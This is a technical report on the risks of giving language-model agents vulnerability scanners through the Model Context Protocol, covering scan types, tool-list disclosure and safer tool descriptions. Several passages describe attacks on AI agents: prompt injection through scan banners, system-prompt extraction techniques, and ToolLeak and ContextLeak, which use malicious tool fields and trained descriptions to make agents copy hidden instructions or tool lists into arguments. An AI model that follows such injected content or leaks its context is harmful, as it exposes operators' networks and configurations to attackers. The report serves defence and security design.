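# Vulnerability scanning tools exposed to language-model agents: information disclosure and misuse risks

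## Vulnerability scanners and how language-model agents use them

A vulnerability scanner is software that probes a computer system and reports the services it runs and the weaknesses it may have. Administrators use scanners to find machines that need patching, and attackers use many of the same programs to look for unpatched targets. Historically, a person chose the target, set the options and read the output, but a language-model agent can now do all three. Such an agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their output, and a company can give it a scanner as one of those tools.

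A language-model agent that can use a vulnerability scanner creates risks through the information it handles and the scans it can start. How serious these risks are depends on the details of how scanners work and how models call them.

### From live machines to suspected weaknesses

The free network scanner Nmap works in phases, finishing each one before it starts the next. It first turns its targets, which may be machine names, single addresses or address ranges, into a list of addresses. It then sends small probes to those addresses to find the machines that respond. Next, it looks up the registered names of those machines. The names alone can disclose a good deal; "payroll-db", for example, suggests that a machine hosts a payroll database.

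The scanner next probes the ports of each live machine. A port is a numbered channel on which a program accepts network connections; web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443. The scanner sorts the ports into states such as open, closed and filtered, where "filtered" usually means that a firewall is dropping the probes.

A scanner can guess which program is using an open port by looking up the port number in a table. It would report a web server on port 80, for example, without checking that one is running there. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates connecting to the port and examining the reply as far more accurate. Many services reply with a banner, a line of text that can include the application, its version and even the operating system. Nmap compares such replies with more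 than 6,500 known service signatures. This method can still fail because an administrator can change the banner to any text, including text that hides the real software.

To find vulnerabilities, the scanner then compares the software it has identified with a database of known weaknesses. The common reference is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue with one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page. Scan results usually give each match a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions of CVSS, a score of 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

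CVSS scores are less exact than they look. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes many of them, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a vulnerability is published without details, NVD analysts assume the worst case and assign 10.0. A 10.0 can therefore mean either that the flaw is that severe or that little is known about it outside the vendor.

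The database has also become less complete. Until 15 April this year, NIST, which runs it, aimed to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE. It then began giving priority to records that meet certain criteria, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). A scanner that relies on the NVD alone will probably miss some newer flaws, but one whose vendor maintains its own database is less affected.

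Even with a complete database, a matching version number only suggests that a flaw is present. Linux distributions often fix a flaw without changing the version number that the service reports, so the scanner flags a flaw that is no longer there. NIST's manual warns of high rates of false positives, and also of false negatives. It adds that scanners rate each weakness separately, although several low-risk weaknesses may together pose a serious risk. It advises that someone with expertise in networking and operating systems interpret the results. When an agent reads them instead, the model has to interpret them, and it often has no information about the machine beyond the scan result.

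### Lookups, ordinary scans and intrusive tests

Besides comparing versions, some scanners send test inputs to a service and check whether its response matches the signature of a known flaw. A few also try to exploit the flaw. The most useful way to sort scans is by the amount and kind of traffic that reaches the target.

A passive lookup reads an inventory, an old scan report or recorded network traffic. It sends nothing to the target, so it cannot crash anything, but its information may be out of date, and listening to traffic misses any machine that sends none. An ordinary active scan finds machines, ports and versions through connections that mostly resemble normal use. NIST notes that such a scan takes up bandwidth, can set off intrusion alarms and causes some older systems to fail. Intrusive testing covers probes that guess passwords, exploit a weakness or are likely to crash a service.

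The line between the last two is less clear than it sounds. Nmap has a library of small scripts for more specialised checks, and Nmap's *Usage and Examples* sorts nearly all of them into "safe" and "intrusive". Safe scripts are those not designed to crash services, consume large amounts of resources or exploit security holes, though the developers say they cannot guarantee that these scripts will never cause trouble. The default set also includes a few mildly intrusive scripts, which the developers advise against running on a network without permission. Some scripts send the target's address to third parties, such as the registries that record who owns an address. Others can add machines they discover to the list of targets, if the user has switched that option on.

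All of these scripts ship with Nmap, and a user switches from one kind to another by changing an option. An agent's capabilities therefore depend on the wrapper, the code that turns its tool call into a run of an existing program. Knowing that an agent can run Nmap is nearly useless without knowing which options the wrapper allows. A wrapper that accepts a machine name and fixes every other option limits the agent to an ordinary scan, whereas one that passes on whatever options the model writes lets it run anything in the library, including password guessing and denial-of-service tests.

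Some scanners log in to the machines they examine with an administrator's account and read the configuration from inside. This gives much more detail than probing from the network, but it also means that the scanning software has administrator credentials for those machines.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a network connection. Without tools, the model lists the steps and "you become its hands" (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

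Tool calling lets a language model use tools without a person having to run them. The application that runs the model adds text to the model's input, next to the user's request, listing each tool's name, its description, and the arguments it accepts with their types. The model can then answer the user directly or write a call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The application recognises the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input as text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

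The model chooses a tool based on its name, description and input format, usually without access to the code behind it. If the description misstates what a scan does, the model has no good way to detect the error. The model's call is only a request, and software outside the model decides whether to run it. Any firm limit on scanning must be built into that software, because instructions in the tool's description can't enforce it.

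### The Model Context Protocol

Agents use most of the scanners in this report through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call external tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

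The standard has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to such applications. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only the context it needs. A scanner's server should therefore receive the name of the machine to scan but not the rest of the chat.

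Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main requests for using tools. With "tools/list", a client asks a server for its tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and input formats. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one for the model. A server may offer a single tool or, like HexStrike AI, put a large collection of scanners behind one connection. With "tools/call", the client sends the name of a tool and the arguments that the model wrote, and the server returns the result, usually as text. The server reports failures the same way, with an explanation, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. This helps when the model has mistyped an address, but the model may also retry a scan that the server refused on purpose.

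The specification requires servers to check all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. It also states that there "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, but in such standards "should" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement. An agent can therefore scan with nobody watching and still comply with the standard.

The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and older tutorials are wrong about parts of it. Clients and servers used to open a session with a handshake, but now each request is independent and carries its own version and client details. For calls over the web, the tool's name also travels in a header, so a company's gateway can block every call to a particular scan without reading the message body. A server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, but it may not change the list as a side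 effect of earlier requests on the same connection. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap targets 30 March 2027 for the next version. Its priorities include "progressive discovery", in which clients learn about tools as they need them instead of receiving the full catalogue at the start.

Servers can be local or remote. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the client starts a local server as a process on its own machine and exchanges messages with it directly, while a remote server receives its messages over the web. A remote server typically serves many clients. For a scanner, the choice determines what the scan can reach, because a local server scans from the user's laptop and a remote one scans from wherever it runs, which may be inside a data centre. According to NIST's manual, scans from inside a network usually uncover more than scans from outside, where firewalls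 block most of the traffic.

Other scanners examine AI software itself. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source program from the Chinese company Tencent that checks more than 75 kinds of AI component against more than 1,400 vulnerability rules and uses a language model to audit the code of MCP servers. This report is about agents that point scanners at other systems, so it discusses programs like AI-Infra-Guard only as examples. Scanners of any kind can also mishandle unusual version numbers. The paper gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, which labels its releases with build numbers such as "b7824". Version-matching software that expects the usual 2.3.1 format either fails on them or silently misjudges them.

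### An invented IT assistant

We use one made-up example throughout. A logistics company gives its staff an IT assistant, which is a chat application that connects a language model to four tools. The inventory and ticket tools are on one MCP server, and the two scanning tools are on another, which runs inside the company's data centre.

| Tool | What it does | What reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
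| Inventory lookup | Returns a machine's owner, purpose and recorded software | Nothing |
| Ordinary scan | Finds open ports and versions and matches them against CVEs | Connections that mostly resemble normal use |
| Intrusive scan | Tries passwords and tests whether flaws are exploitable | Traffic that may crash the service |
| Ticket | Opens a repair request for the team that owns the machine | Nothing |

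An accountant reads about a serious flaw in a popular web server and asks the assistant whether it affects the invoicing system. The host has already sent "tools/list" to both servers, so the model's input contains her question and all four tool descriptions. The model writes a call to the inventory lookup. The lookup returns a machine name ("invoices-02"), its owner (the finance-systems team) and a software version recorded eight months ago.

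Eight-month-old data is too old to settle the question, so the model writes a call to the ordinary scan with that machine's name as the argument. The client passes the call to the scanning server, where code checks that the machine is within scope, which covers the systems the assistant may scan and the kinds of probe the company permits on them. The wrapper then starts the scanner with fixed options. A minute later, the scan returns two open ports, the web server's current version, and one suspected match with a score of 9.8.

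The model opens a ticket for the finance-systems team with these details. It tells the accountant that the system may be affected and that the responsible team will check. It never calls the intrusive scan, although the scan's description was in its input throughout.

The assistant worked as intended here, but four parties with different interests had a stake in the scan. The operator is the company's IT department, which set up the assistant and wants flaws repaired without outages. The user is the accountant, who wanted a yes or no and does not need a list of open ports. The system owner is the finance-systems team, which took no part in the conversation but would have had to deal with the consequences if the scan had knocked invoicing offline. If the company rents the machine, the owner may instead be an outside firm that never agreed to any scan. The fourth party is the model provider,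 the company that supplies the language model. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the scan result went there too. The provider does not want its model to help attackers, but it sees only text, and a request to scan "invoices-02" looks the same whether or not the person making it has permission.

### Prompt injection, least privilege and the confused deputy

Three terms from computer security describe most of what can go wrong with this assistant.

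Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts carry authority. The attacker doesn't need access to the chat. Yang and colleagues include instructions hidden in content that an agent processes in their list of weaknesses that appear only when the agent runs. Scan results are such content, and parts of them, such as banners, come directly from the scanned machine.

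Least privilege is the principle that a component should have only the authority its current task needs. Answering the accountant's question required a lookup, one ordinary scan of one machine, and a ticket. The assistant could also have run intrusive scans on every machine in scope, which was far more authority than it needed. The company could have set the server to refuse calls to the intrusive scan. It could also have changed the tool visibility, meaning which tools the host offers the agent at a given step, so that the intrusive scan never appeared in the model's input.

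A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose company policy bars an accountant from scanning the personnel department's servers, and the firewall blocks her laptop from reaching them. The scanning server sits in the data centre and can reach them. If it checks only that a request comes from the language-model assistant, and not who asked the assistant, she can get the scan by asking for it, without injecting anything or breaking into any system.

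Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a narrower case under the same name, in which an MCP server forwards requests to an outside service using one shared identity for all its clients. A user approves access once, and the browser stores a record of the approval. An attacker then sends the user a crafted link, the outside service finds the stored record and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gets access in the user's name. The server can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each client. In the accountant's case, the equivalent fix is for the scanning server to check the permissions of the person who asked, which it can do only if the host sends a trustworthy identity with the call.

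### Disclosure and misuse

Giving a scanner to an agent risks disclosure and misuse. Disclosure means that someone learns something about a system that its owner would have kept from them. The information may come from the scan results, from flaws in the software that connects the scanner to the agent, or from the tool list, which can show what the company scans and with which products. Misuse means running a scan that should not be run. An attacker may have built the agent for that purpose, injected text may have redirected a legitimate agent, or the agent may have exceeded its scope to make the scan more thorough.

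Disclosure and misuse can each lead to the other. NIST lists choosing targets for penetration tests, which are authorised trial attacks, among the uses of port and service data. An unauthorised attacker can use a leaked scan result in the same way, and an unauthorised scan produces new results that can leak. However, a remedy for one risk may not address the other. Removing the intrusive scan from the assistant leaves version numbers in an existing ticket, and deleting those numbers will not stop an ordinary scan from crashing an old machine in the warehouse.

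## What an agent's list of tools reveals, and to whom

An agent's tool list contains information about a company even before the agent scans anything. The tools' names, descriptions and input formats are meant for the model, but they also show an outsider what the agent can do, and often something about the network it works on. Tool enumeration means obtaining this list, either with a protocol request or by asking the model.

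*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues 38 threats to systems built on MCP, including "Tool Manifest Reconnaissance" (MCP-34), in which an attacker reads the tool list, or manifest. The researchers point out that an attacker normally has to scan a system to learn what it offers, while an MCP server gives its tool list to any client that connects. The attack scenarios in the entry are illustrations, not real incidents. The paper also evaluates five security products for MCP, and its table lists none of them as covering MCP-34, so a company that relies on one may get no warning.

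### What each part of an entry gives away

Shen and colleagues give examples for each part of an entry. The name "read_all_files" reveals a powerful capability. A description may name the internal database that the tool connects to, and an example value may show that a server can read system files. Entries for scanners are worse in one respect, because they describe the company's network. The table shows a carelessly written entry for the intrusive scan at our invented logistics company.

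| Part of the entry | What it might contain | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "nmap_intrusive_scan" | Which scanner the company uses, and that the agent can do more than look things up |
| Description | "Scans the finance and warehouse networks. Avoid the warehouse controllers, which crash." | Which networks the scanner can reach, and which machines are fragile |
| Parameters | A choice of four sites, and a field for a stored login | How the company divides its network, and that the scanner holds credentials |
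| Example value | "invoices-02" | The name of a real machine, and the pattern for guessing others |
| Version string | A wrapper release from last year | Which published flaws may still work against the wrapper |

The warning about the warehouse controllers makes the model less likely to crash them, but an attacker who reads it learns which machines are easy to crash.

A combination of entries can also reveal how tools are used together. For example, someone who sees that the assistant has both a scanning tool and a ticket tool can guess that scan results end up in tickets. An attacker who wants the results may then find the ticket system easier to attack than the scanner.

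A tool list reveals little if it comes from an unmodified public program. Anyone can download HexStrike AI and read its tool entries, so the list of a company that installed it unchanged reveals only that the company runs it.

### Strangers who ask the server

The most direct way to get a tool list is to connect to an MCP server and send "tools/list". A stranger can do this if the server doesn't require a login, and the protocol leaves that choice to the operator. Two studies from 2026 measured how often servers on the public internet require one.

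In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 addresses with traces typical of MCP. They sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

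Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no login. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a fixed token or key, which works like a shared password. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in to a service and grant an application limited access to it.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one was a customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The team probably counted some deployments more than once. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers it examined closely, 387 were redundant, for example because one service ran at several addresses.

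The second measurement comes from an independent researcher. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered candidates from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code repositories and directories of MCP servers, in four runs between 15 and 24 July. This produced 640 confirmed servers. Padilla tested 414 of them by sending requests and examining the replies, and found that 380 of those tested (91.8%) had no OAuth.

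The 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, but some of these still required a token or a key, although Padilla at one point calls the whole group unauthenticated. In the only run that counted them separately, 106 out of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone call their tools. Among Zhou and colleagues' servers, the comparable share without OAuth is just under 70%. Part of the gap is probably because Padilla left out servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, which skewed the tested group towards open ones.

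The two samples suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of public MCP servers give their tool list to anyone. Neither figure is specific to scanners, and both studies leave out servers that run on a user's own computer or inside a private network, where a company would normally put a scanning server. Many of the public servers are also short-lived. In Padilla's third run, 193 of the 464 servers were gone three days later.

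Padilla's discovery program saved the name and description of every tool it found and used them, along with other signals, to give each server a priority score from 0 to 100. Based on their names and descriptions, 687 tools across the 640 servers appeared to run operating-system commands without asking for a login. An attacker could collect tool lists in bulk and rank targets the same way without calling any of the tools.

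However, a stranger who can list a server's tools can usually call them too. If the logistics company's scanning server required no login, anyone who could reach it could run scans from inside the data centre, and the wording of its tool descriptions would hardly matter. Requiring a login stops strangers from both listing and calling the tools, and Shen and colleagues put it first among their remedies for MCP-34.

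### Users who ask the model

A login keeps strangers out, but the accountant and her colleagues can still use the chat window. The host has put all four tool entries in the model's input, including the one for the intrusive scan, which she may not use. *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE, notes that an attacker may simply ask an agent which tools it has.

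The model can also disclose a tool while refusing to use it. tianpan.co's *Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call* describes a customer who asks a support agent for a refund and learns from the refusal that a refund tool exists and that only managers may use it. Clarifying questions have the same effect. If the accountant asks for a password test and the assistant asks which stored login to use, she learns that the scanner has more than one. The post estimates that most agents leak on 15–40% of such probes at first, but it gives no data.

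The largest test of questioning models for information concerns system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's request. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that asks other models about these instructions, and ran it against 41 commercial models. The agent chooses among 28 hand-designed techniques. Half use a single message, such as asking the model to describe itself, and half spread the request over a conversation.

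After each attempt, the agent updates a score for the technique it used:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts with all techniques. The second term is large for techniques that the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on the first one that works. The agent had up to 20 attempts per model, but a single request for the model to describe itself was enough for 33 of the 41 models.

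Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate in extracting system prompts. By their definition, this means that all 41 models gave fairly consistent accounts of their instructions. For most of the models, the researchers had no copy of the real system prompt to compare with, so they measured how closely a model's answers agreed with each other. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The researchers computed the similarity between answers obtained with the same technique and between answers obtained with different techniques, then averaged the two. They counted an extraction as successful if this consistency score was at least 0.7.

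A consistent account can still be wrong or nearly empty. The researchers rated 68% of the extractions as weak because they contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, and almost any two descriptions of that kind will agree. For 11 of the 41 models, the agent extracted the wrong developer's name, and for six of those, no technique it used produced the right one. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word. The team also reached the models through a service that resells access, rather than through finished products, so some may have had little hidden text to extract.

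But the method did well where the researchers could check it. xAI publishes the system prompt of its model Grok, and the extracted version had a similarity of 0.89 to the official one. In their controlled tests, the consistency score had a correlation of 0.94 with the true similarity. We think the study shows that models often disclose the substance of their instructions to a persistent user, though it doesn't show that anyone has recovered the actual text of 41 secret prompts.

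*Just Ask* did not measure leaks of tool lists, but they are part of the same input, so they probably leak in much the same way. A paraphrase is often enough. An employee who gets the assistant to say that it can test passwords on machines in the data centre has learned the important part without seeing the tool's entry in the list, although she can't be sure that the model didn't make it up.

### Tools that request the agent's context

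An agent can send its tool list to an attacker even if access requires a login and the model does not reveal the list when asked. An MCP server cannot see other servers' tools, but the model has access to all of them and writes the arguments for every call. A malicious tool can therefore obtain the list by including an input field for the agent's context.

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called ToolLeak. The attacker offers the agent a tool with a required field, described as holding the agent's own hidden instructions. Models that refused to recite their instructions in a chat often copied them into the field. The researchers attribute this to models treating arguments as routine form-filling, which their safety training covers less well.

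They first tested ToolLeak on simulations of six coding agents, built from a public collection of leaked system prompts. The extracted text had an average similarity to those prompts of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the agent, while no older attack exceeded 0.70 on any of them. They then tested 25 combinations of real agents and models, and ToolLeak recovered the most text in 18. Since the real prompts are secret, they scored each attack by its share of all the sentences that any attack had found, so a perfect score doesn't mean the attack recovered the complete prompt. Some models were harder to attack. With GPT-5, no method extracted anything from four of the five agents that offered it.

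In ToolLeak, the attacker extracts the text from their own copy of the agent. This works for commercial products because every customer gets the same built-in tools and instructions. The attack does not reveal what a particular customer has added, such as a scanner for its data centre.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets the victim's own list of tools. The attacker publishes a malicious tool and waits for someone to install it. The agent must then choose that tool over the legitimate ones and include its context in the arguments. The researchers trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions that make the agent do both. They created 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation and three to five harmless tools. The model earned a reward when the simulated agent chose the malicious tool, and a further reward that grew with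 the share of the user's tool names that appeared in the arguments.

They then tested the resulting tools on 200 new simulated users. When the attack targeted the tool list, the agent chose the malicious tool in 86% of cases, and in those cases the arguments it passed contained on average 65% of the user's tool names. Including users whose agent never chose the tool, the attacker got about 56% of the names. The attack also worked on models it had not been trained against. GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool in 85% of cases and disclosed on average 84% of the names in those cases, or about 71% across all users.

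These users had short tool lists, and the attack became less effective as the lists grew. It was also less successful in the closest thing to a field test, where Claude Code had 20 tools and picked the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. That test targeted the agent's memory, not its tool list. Even so, a 22% chance per task adds up quickly if the tool stays installed.

Both attacks require someone to connect a malicious tool to the agent. The logistics company's IT department can prevent this by deciding which servers the assistant may use, but it can't leave that decision to software that looks for suspicious tool descriptions. Jia and colleagues ran four such detectors on 200 of their malicious tools, and each missed at least 98% of those built to steal tool lists, because the descriptions contain no obvious instruction to misbehave.

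Checking a tool call's arguments before sending them looks more promising for protecting tool lists than for protecting other kinds of context, because the host knows the exact name of every tool and could hold back any call that contains several of those names. An attacker could get around this by having the model paraphrase the names, but would then receive a less precise list.

### Is enumeration a vulnerability?

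Invicti, a company that sells web application security scanners, treats tool enumeration as a vulnerability in its own right. Its *LLM Tool Usage Exposure* describes a model that discloses its tools when asked, and advises operators to make the model refuse or answer in general terms, and to block messages with phrases such as "list tools" or "what can you do". The company's reasoning, given in *When your AI chatbot does more than chat*, is that tools are an underestimated target for attackers and that some may let an attacker run code on the server.

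The makers of the open-source agent OpenClaw responded differently. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the project's analysis of threats to its own software, includes tool enumeration, lists no specific measure against it and rates the remaining risk as low. Invicti's overview page *LLM* also rates tool exposure as low, below system prompt leakage (medium) and prompt injection (high). Invicti and OpenClaw disagree about whether a low risk justifies making the agent less open with its users.

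We think an agent usually doesn't need to hide its list of tools from users, partly because users have good reasons to ask about it. "What can you do?" is a sensible first question to ask a new assistant. The accountant can't request a scan if she doesn't know that the assistant runs them, and she can't guard against starting an intrusive one by accident if she doesn't know it exists. The finance-systems team has an even stronger interest in knowing, since the scans run on its machines. MCP's recommendation that a human should be able to deny tool calls also makes little sense if the human isn't allowed to know about the tools.

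A filter on such phrases would therefore mostly block people who mean no harm. Suppose 2,000 employees each ask the question once a year and two of them mean harm. A filter that catches every instance blocks 1,998 harmless questions along with the two harmful ones, and the two people who mean harm can rephrase theirs. Invicti gives no false-alarm rate for its advice. The filter also conflicts with Invicti's own suggestion that the model describe its features in general terms, because a blocked question never reaches the model.

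Instructing the model not to reveal its prompt takes less work, but it does little. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models, using system prompts they had written. Without protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this to 0.676. A much longer instruction that described the known attack techniques lowered it to 0.587, which still leaves much of the content exposed. Operators can expect such instructions to deter little more than casual curiosity.

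The deeper objection is that nothing important should depend on keeping the tool list secret. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. The same reasoning applies to tool lists, which reach the model and leak in the same way as system prompts. Cryptographers have similarly held since the nineteenth century that a system should remain secure when the attacker knows everything about its design except the keys.

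This principle covers how a system works, so it doesn't require a company to publish everything. A tool entry can also contain confidential facts about particular machines, such as an internal address or the weakness of the warehouse controllers. The remedy, which the next section covers, is to keep those facts out of the entry, because a model can't be relied on to guard text that it has to read. But the company should assume that attackers know what the assistant can do.

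Invicti's other advice is sounder. It recommends logging repeated attempts to list an agent's tools, and Shen and colleagues likewise suggest recording who requests tool lists. It is normal for an employee to ask what the assistant can do, but fifty rephrasings of that question from the same account in an hour are worth investigating. Invicti also recommends giving the model only the tools it needs, which leaves less to disclose.

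### What an attacker gains from the list

An agent's tool list helps an attacker decide where to spend effort. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* notes that knowing an agent's tools shows which data it can reach and how it could send data out, such as by email. An agent that can scan a data centre is a more valuable target than one that looks up holiday allowances. Product names and version numbers narrow the search further, because the attacker can look up known flaws in that scanner or its wrapper.

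The list also helps attackers tailor an attack. After extracting the prompts of the six coding agents, Xie and colleagues used what they had learned to write injected text that made the agents run commands. They wrote all six versions from one template, changing only the name of each agent's command tool, some wording to avoid refusals, and minor formatting. Their experiments compare different ways of injecting text, so they don't show how much the leaked details contributed to the attack's success.

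The list contains no scan results or passwords, unless someone carelessly wrote them into a description, and knowing a tool's name doesn't give anyone permission to call it. Someone with access to the chat often doesn't need the name, because an agent is meant to turn a plain request into the right call. An employee who wants to know whether the personnel server has weak passwords can just ask, and the model will look for a suitable tool.

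A company can assess its exposure by considering what an attacker could newly do if it published the list. If they could find the warehouse controllers, the description needs editing. If they could start an intrusive scan, the scanning server isn't checking who sent the request, and hiding the list wouldn't fix that.

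## Writing tool descriptions that disclose less

A tool description has to contain enough for the model to choose the tool and call it correctly, and anyone who obtains the description learns the same information. A company should therefore leave out confidential facts, but omitting too much leads to mistakes, such as probing the wrong machine or running a password test that nobody asked for. Most of the facts that would help an attacker can be left out without causing such mistakes, because the model doesn't need them.

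### What the model needs to know

To call a tool correctly, the model needs to know the tool's purpose, inputs and limits, and when not to use it. Machine names, address ranges, product versions, credentials and internal procedures can usually stay on the server, where code applies them when a call arrives.

An editor can cut a sentence from an entry if the model would make equally good decisions without it, or if the server could make the decision instead. For example, without "Use the second stored login for finance machines," the model would sometimes pick the wrong login, but the server can look up the right one, so the sentence can go. "Do not use this tool to test passwords" should stay because the server never receives the user's request.

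The same questions apply to the less visible fields. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an entry can also include a display title, a format for the tool's output, and annotations about its behaviour. The output format is easy to overlook, but a field for recovered passwords indicates that the scanner guesses passwords, even if the description omits this. A server can also mark an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, where network equipment can read it. The specification advises against this for passwords, keys and personal data. We would also keep the names of scanned machines out of headers, since they would otherwise accumulate in proxy logs.

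### Rewriting the scan tool's entry

The engineer who built the wrapper at our invented logistics company also wrote the first entry for the ordinary scan. The table shows how the IT department might rewrite it.

| Field | First version | Rewritten version | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "nmap_dc_scan" | "scan_one_machine" | The model loses a clue about the output, because it has read about Nmap in training |
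| Purpose | "Runs Nmap through wrapper 2.1 on scan-03." | "Finds open ports and software versions on one company machine and lists known flaws that may apply." | A few more words |
| Range | The address ranges of the finance and warehouse networks | "Works only on machines that the IT department has approved." | Some calls that the server has to refuse |
| Warning | "Avoid the warehouse controllers, which crash." | "Sends traffic to the machine and can disrupt old equipment." | Someone must keep a list of fragile machines on the server |
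| Target | A machine name or address, such as "invoices-02" | An identifier returned by the inventory lookup | An extra lookup, and no scans of machines missing from the inventory |
| Login | A choice of stored logins | No field, because the server chooses | The user can't ask for a different login |
| Results | "Post scores above 9.0 to the finance security channel." | "Matches are suspected flaws, not confirmed ones." | Other software must handle the posting |

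The original warning protected the warehouse controllers only if the model followed it. A server with a list of fragile machines can block scans of them regardless of what the model requests. The general warning still gives the model a reason to hesitate, and it reveals only information already in NIST's manual.

Changing the target field has the biggest drawback. A free text field lets an employee try one machine name after another. Requiring an identifier from the inventory prevents this if the identifier is opaque, meaning that it has no internal structure to guess from. The specification recommends opaque identifiers. It also recommends that the server check the caller's permission on every call, because an identifier is only a name. However, the assistant could no longer scan machines missing from the inventory, which are often the ones that nobody patches. A company with a poor inventory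 may do better to keep the free text field, replace the example with an invented name and rely on the server's permission check.

The new name leaves out the product but still describes the action. Shortening it to "scan" would disclose even less, but it could clash with another server's tool, because under the specification, tool names are only expected to be unique within one server. A host connected to two servers that each have a "scan" tool would have to add a prefix to tell them apart.

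### Evidence that descriptions affect tool choice

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of tools on 10,831 public MCP servers with the code behind them. The most common defect was a repeated tool name (7,894 cases). There were also 3,449 cases of parameters described with the wrong meaning, 931 of undeclared behaviour and 773 of undeclared side effects. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, classified the defects, so the counts are approximate. The last two defects matter most for scanners. For example, a tool described as a version check might also try default passwords.

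The researchers then tested how such defects change a model's choices. For ten types of server, they had a language model write descriptions that were good or poor in one respect while the code stayed the same. They named each tool with a random identifier so the name gave no clues. They gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests per server type, ranging from very short ("Read file.") to fully specified.

| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference |
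|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy: whether the text matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness: parameters, return values, side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

The first two effects, given in the paper as +11.6% and +8.8%, are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, a clear statement of purpose made the model almost three times as likely to choose the tool, and accuracy made it more than twice as likely. The effect of functionality was greatest for short requests (14.2 points), where the model has little other information to base its choice on. The accountant's question about the invoicing system is a short request.

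These figures measure how often the model chose a tool, not whether it completed the task, and they come from one model released in 2024. Wang and colleagues also did not test the effect of removing confidential details. Still, none of the four qualities requires a machine name or an address range, so the results give no reason to expect that removing these details would make the model choose worse. The results do suggest that shortening the statement of purpose would be a mistake. Conciseness improved tool selection so little that a developer has no reason to cut a useful warning.

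In a second test, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers with similar functions and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests. They compare this with the 20% expected by chance, but don't report how often the model had chosen the same servers before the rewrite, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

### Error messages

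Error messages need similar editing, because the model may repeat them to the user and an attacker can deliberately trigger them. The IT department might rewrite the scan tool's messages as follows.

| Failure | First version | Rewritten version | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is not approved | The machine's address and the permitted ranges | "This machine is not available for scanning. Do not try another scan. Refer the user to the IT department." | The user can't tell a forbidden machine from a mistyped one |
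| The scanner's login has expired | The account's name and a command for renewing it | "The scanner has a fault. Reference 4417." | Only someone with access to the server's log can find the cause |
| The user has reached the scan limit | "Wait before retrying." | "Scan limit reached. Do not repeat this scan today." | A legitimate second scan has to wait |
| The scan has run too long | The scanner's raw output so far | "The scan is still running. Do not start another one." | The user gets no partial results |

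The first message should be the same whether the machine is forbidden or doesn't exist. Otherwise an employee could submit a list of likely names and learn from the replies which machines exist.

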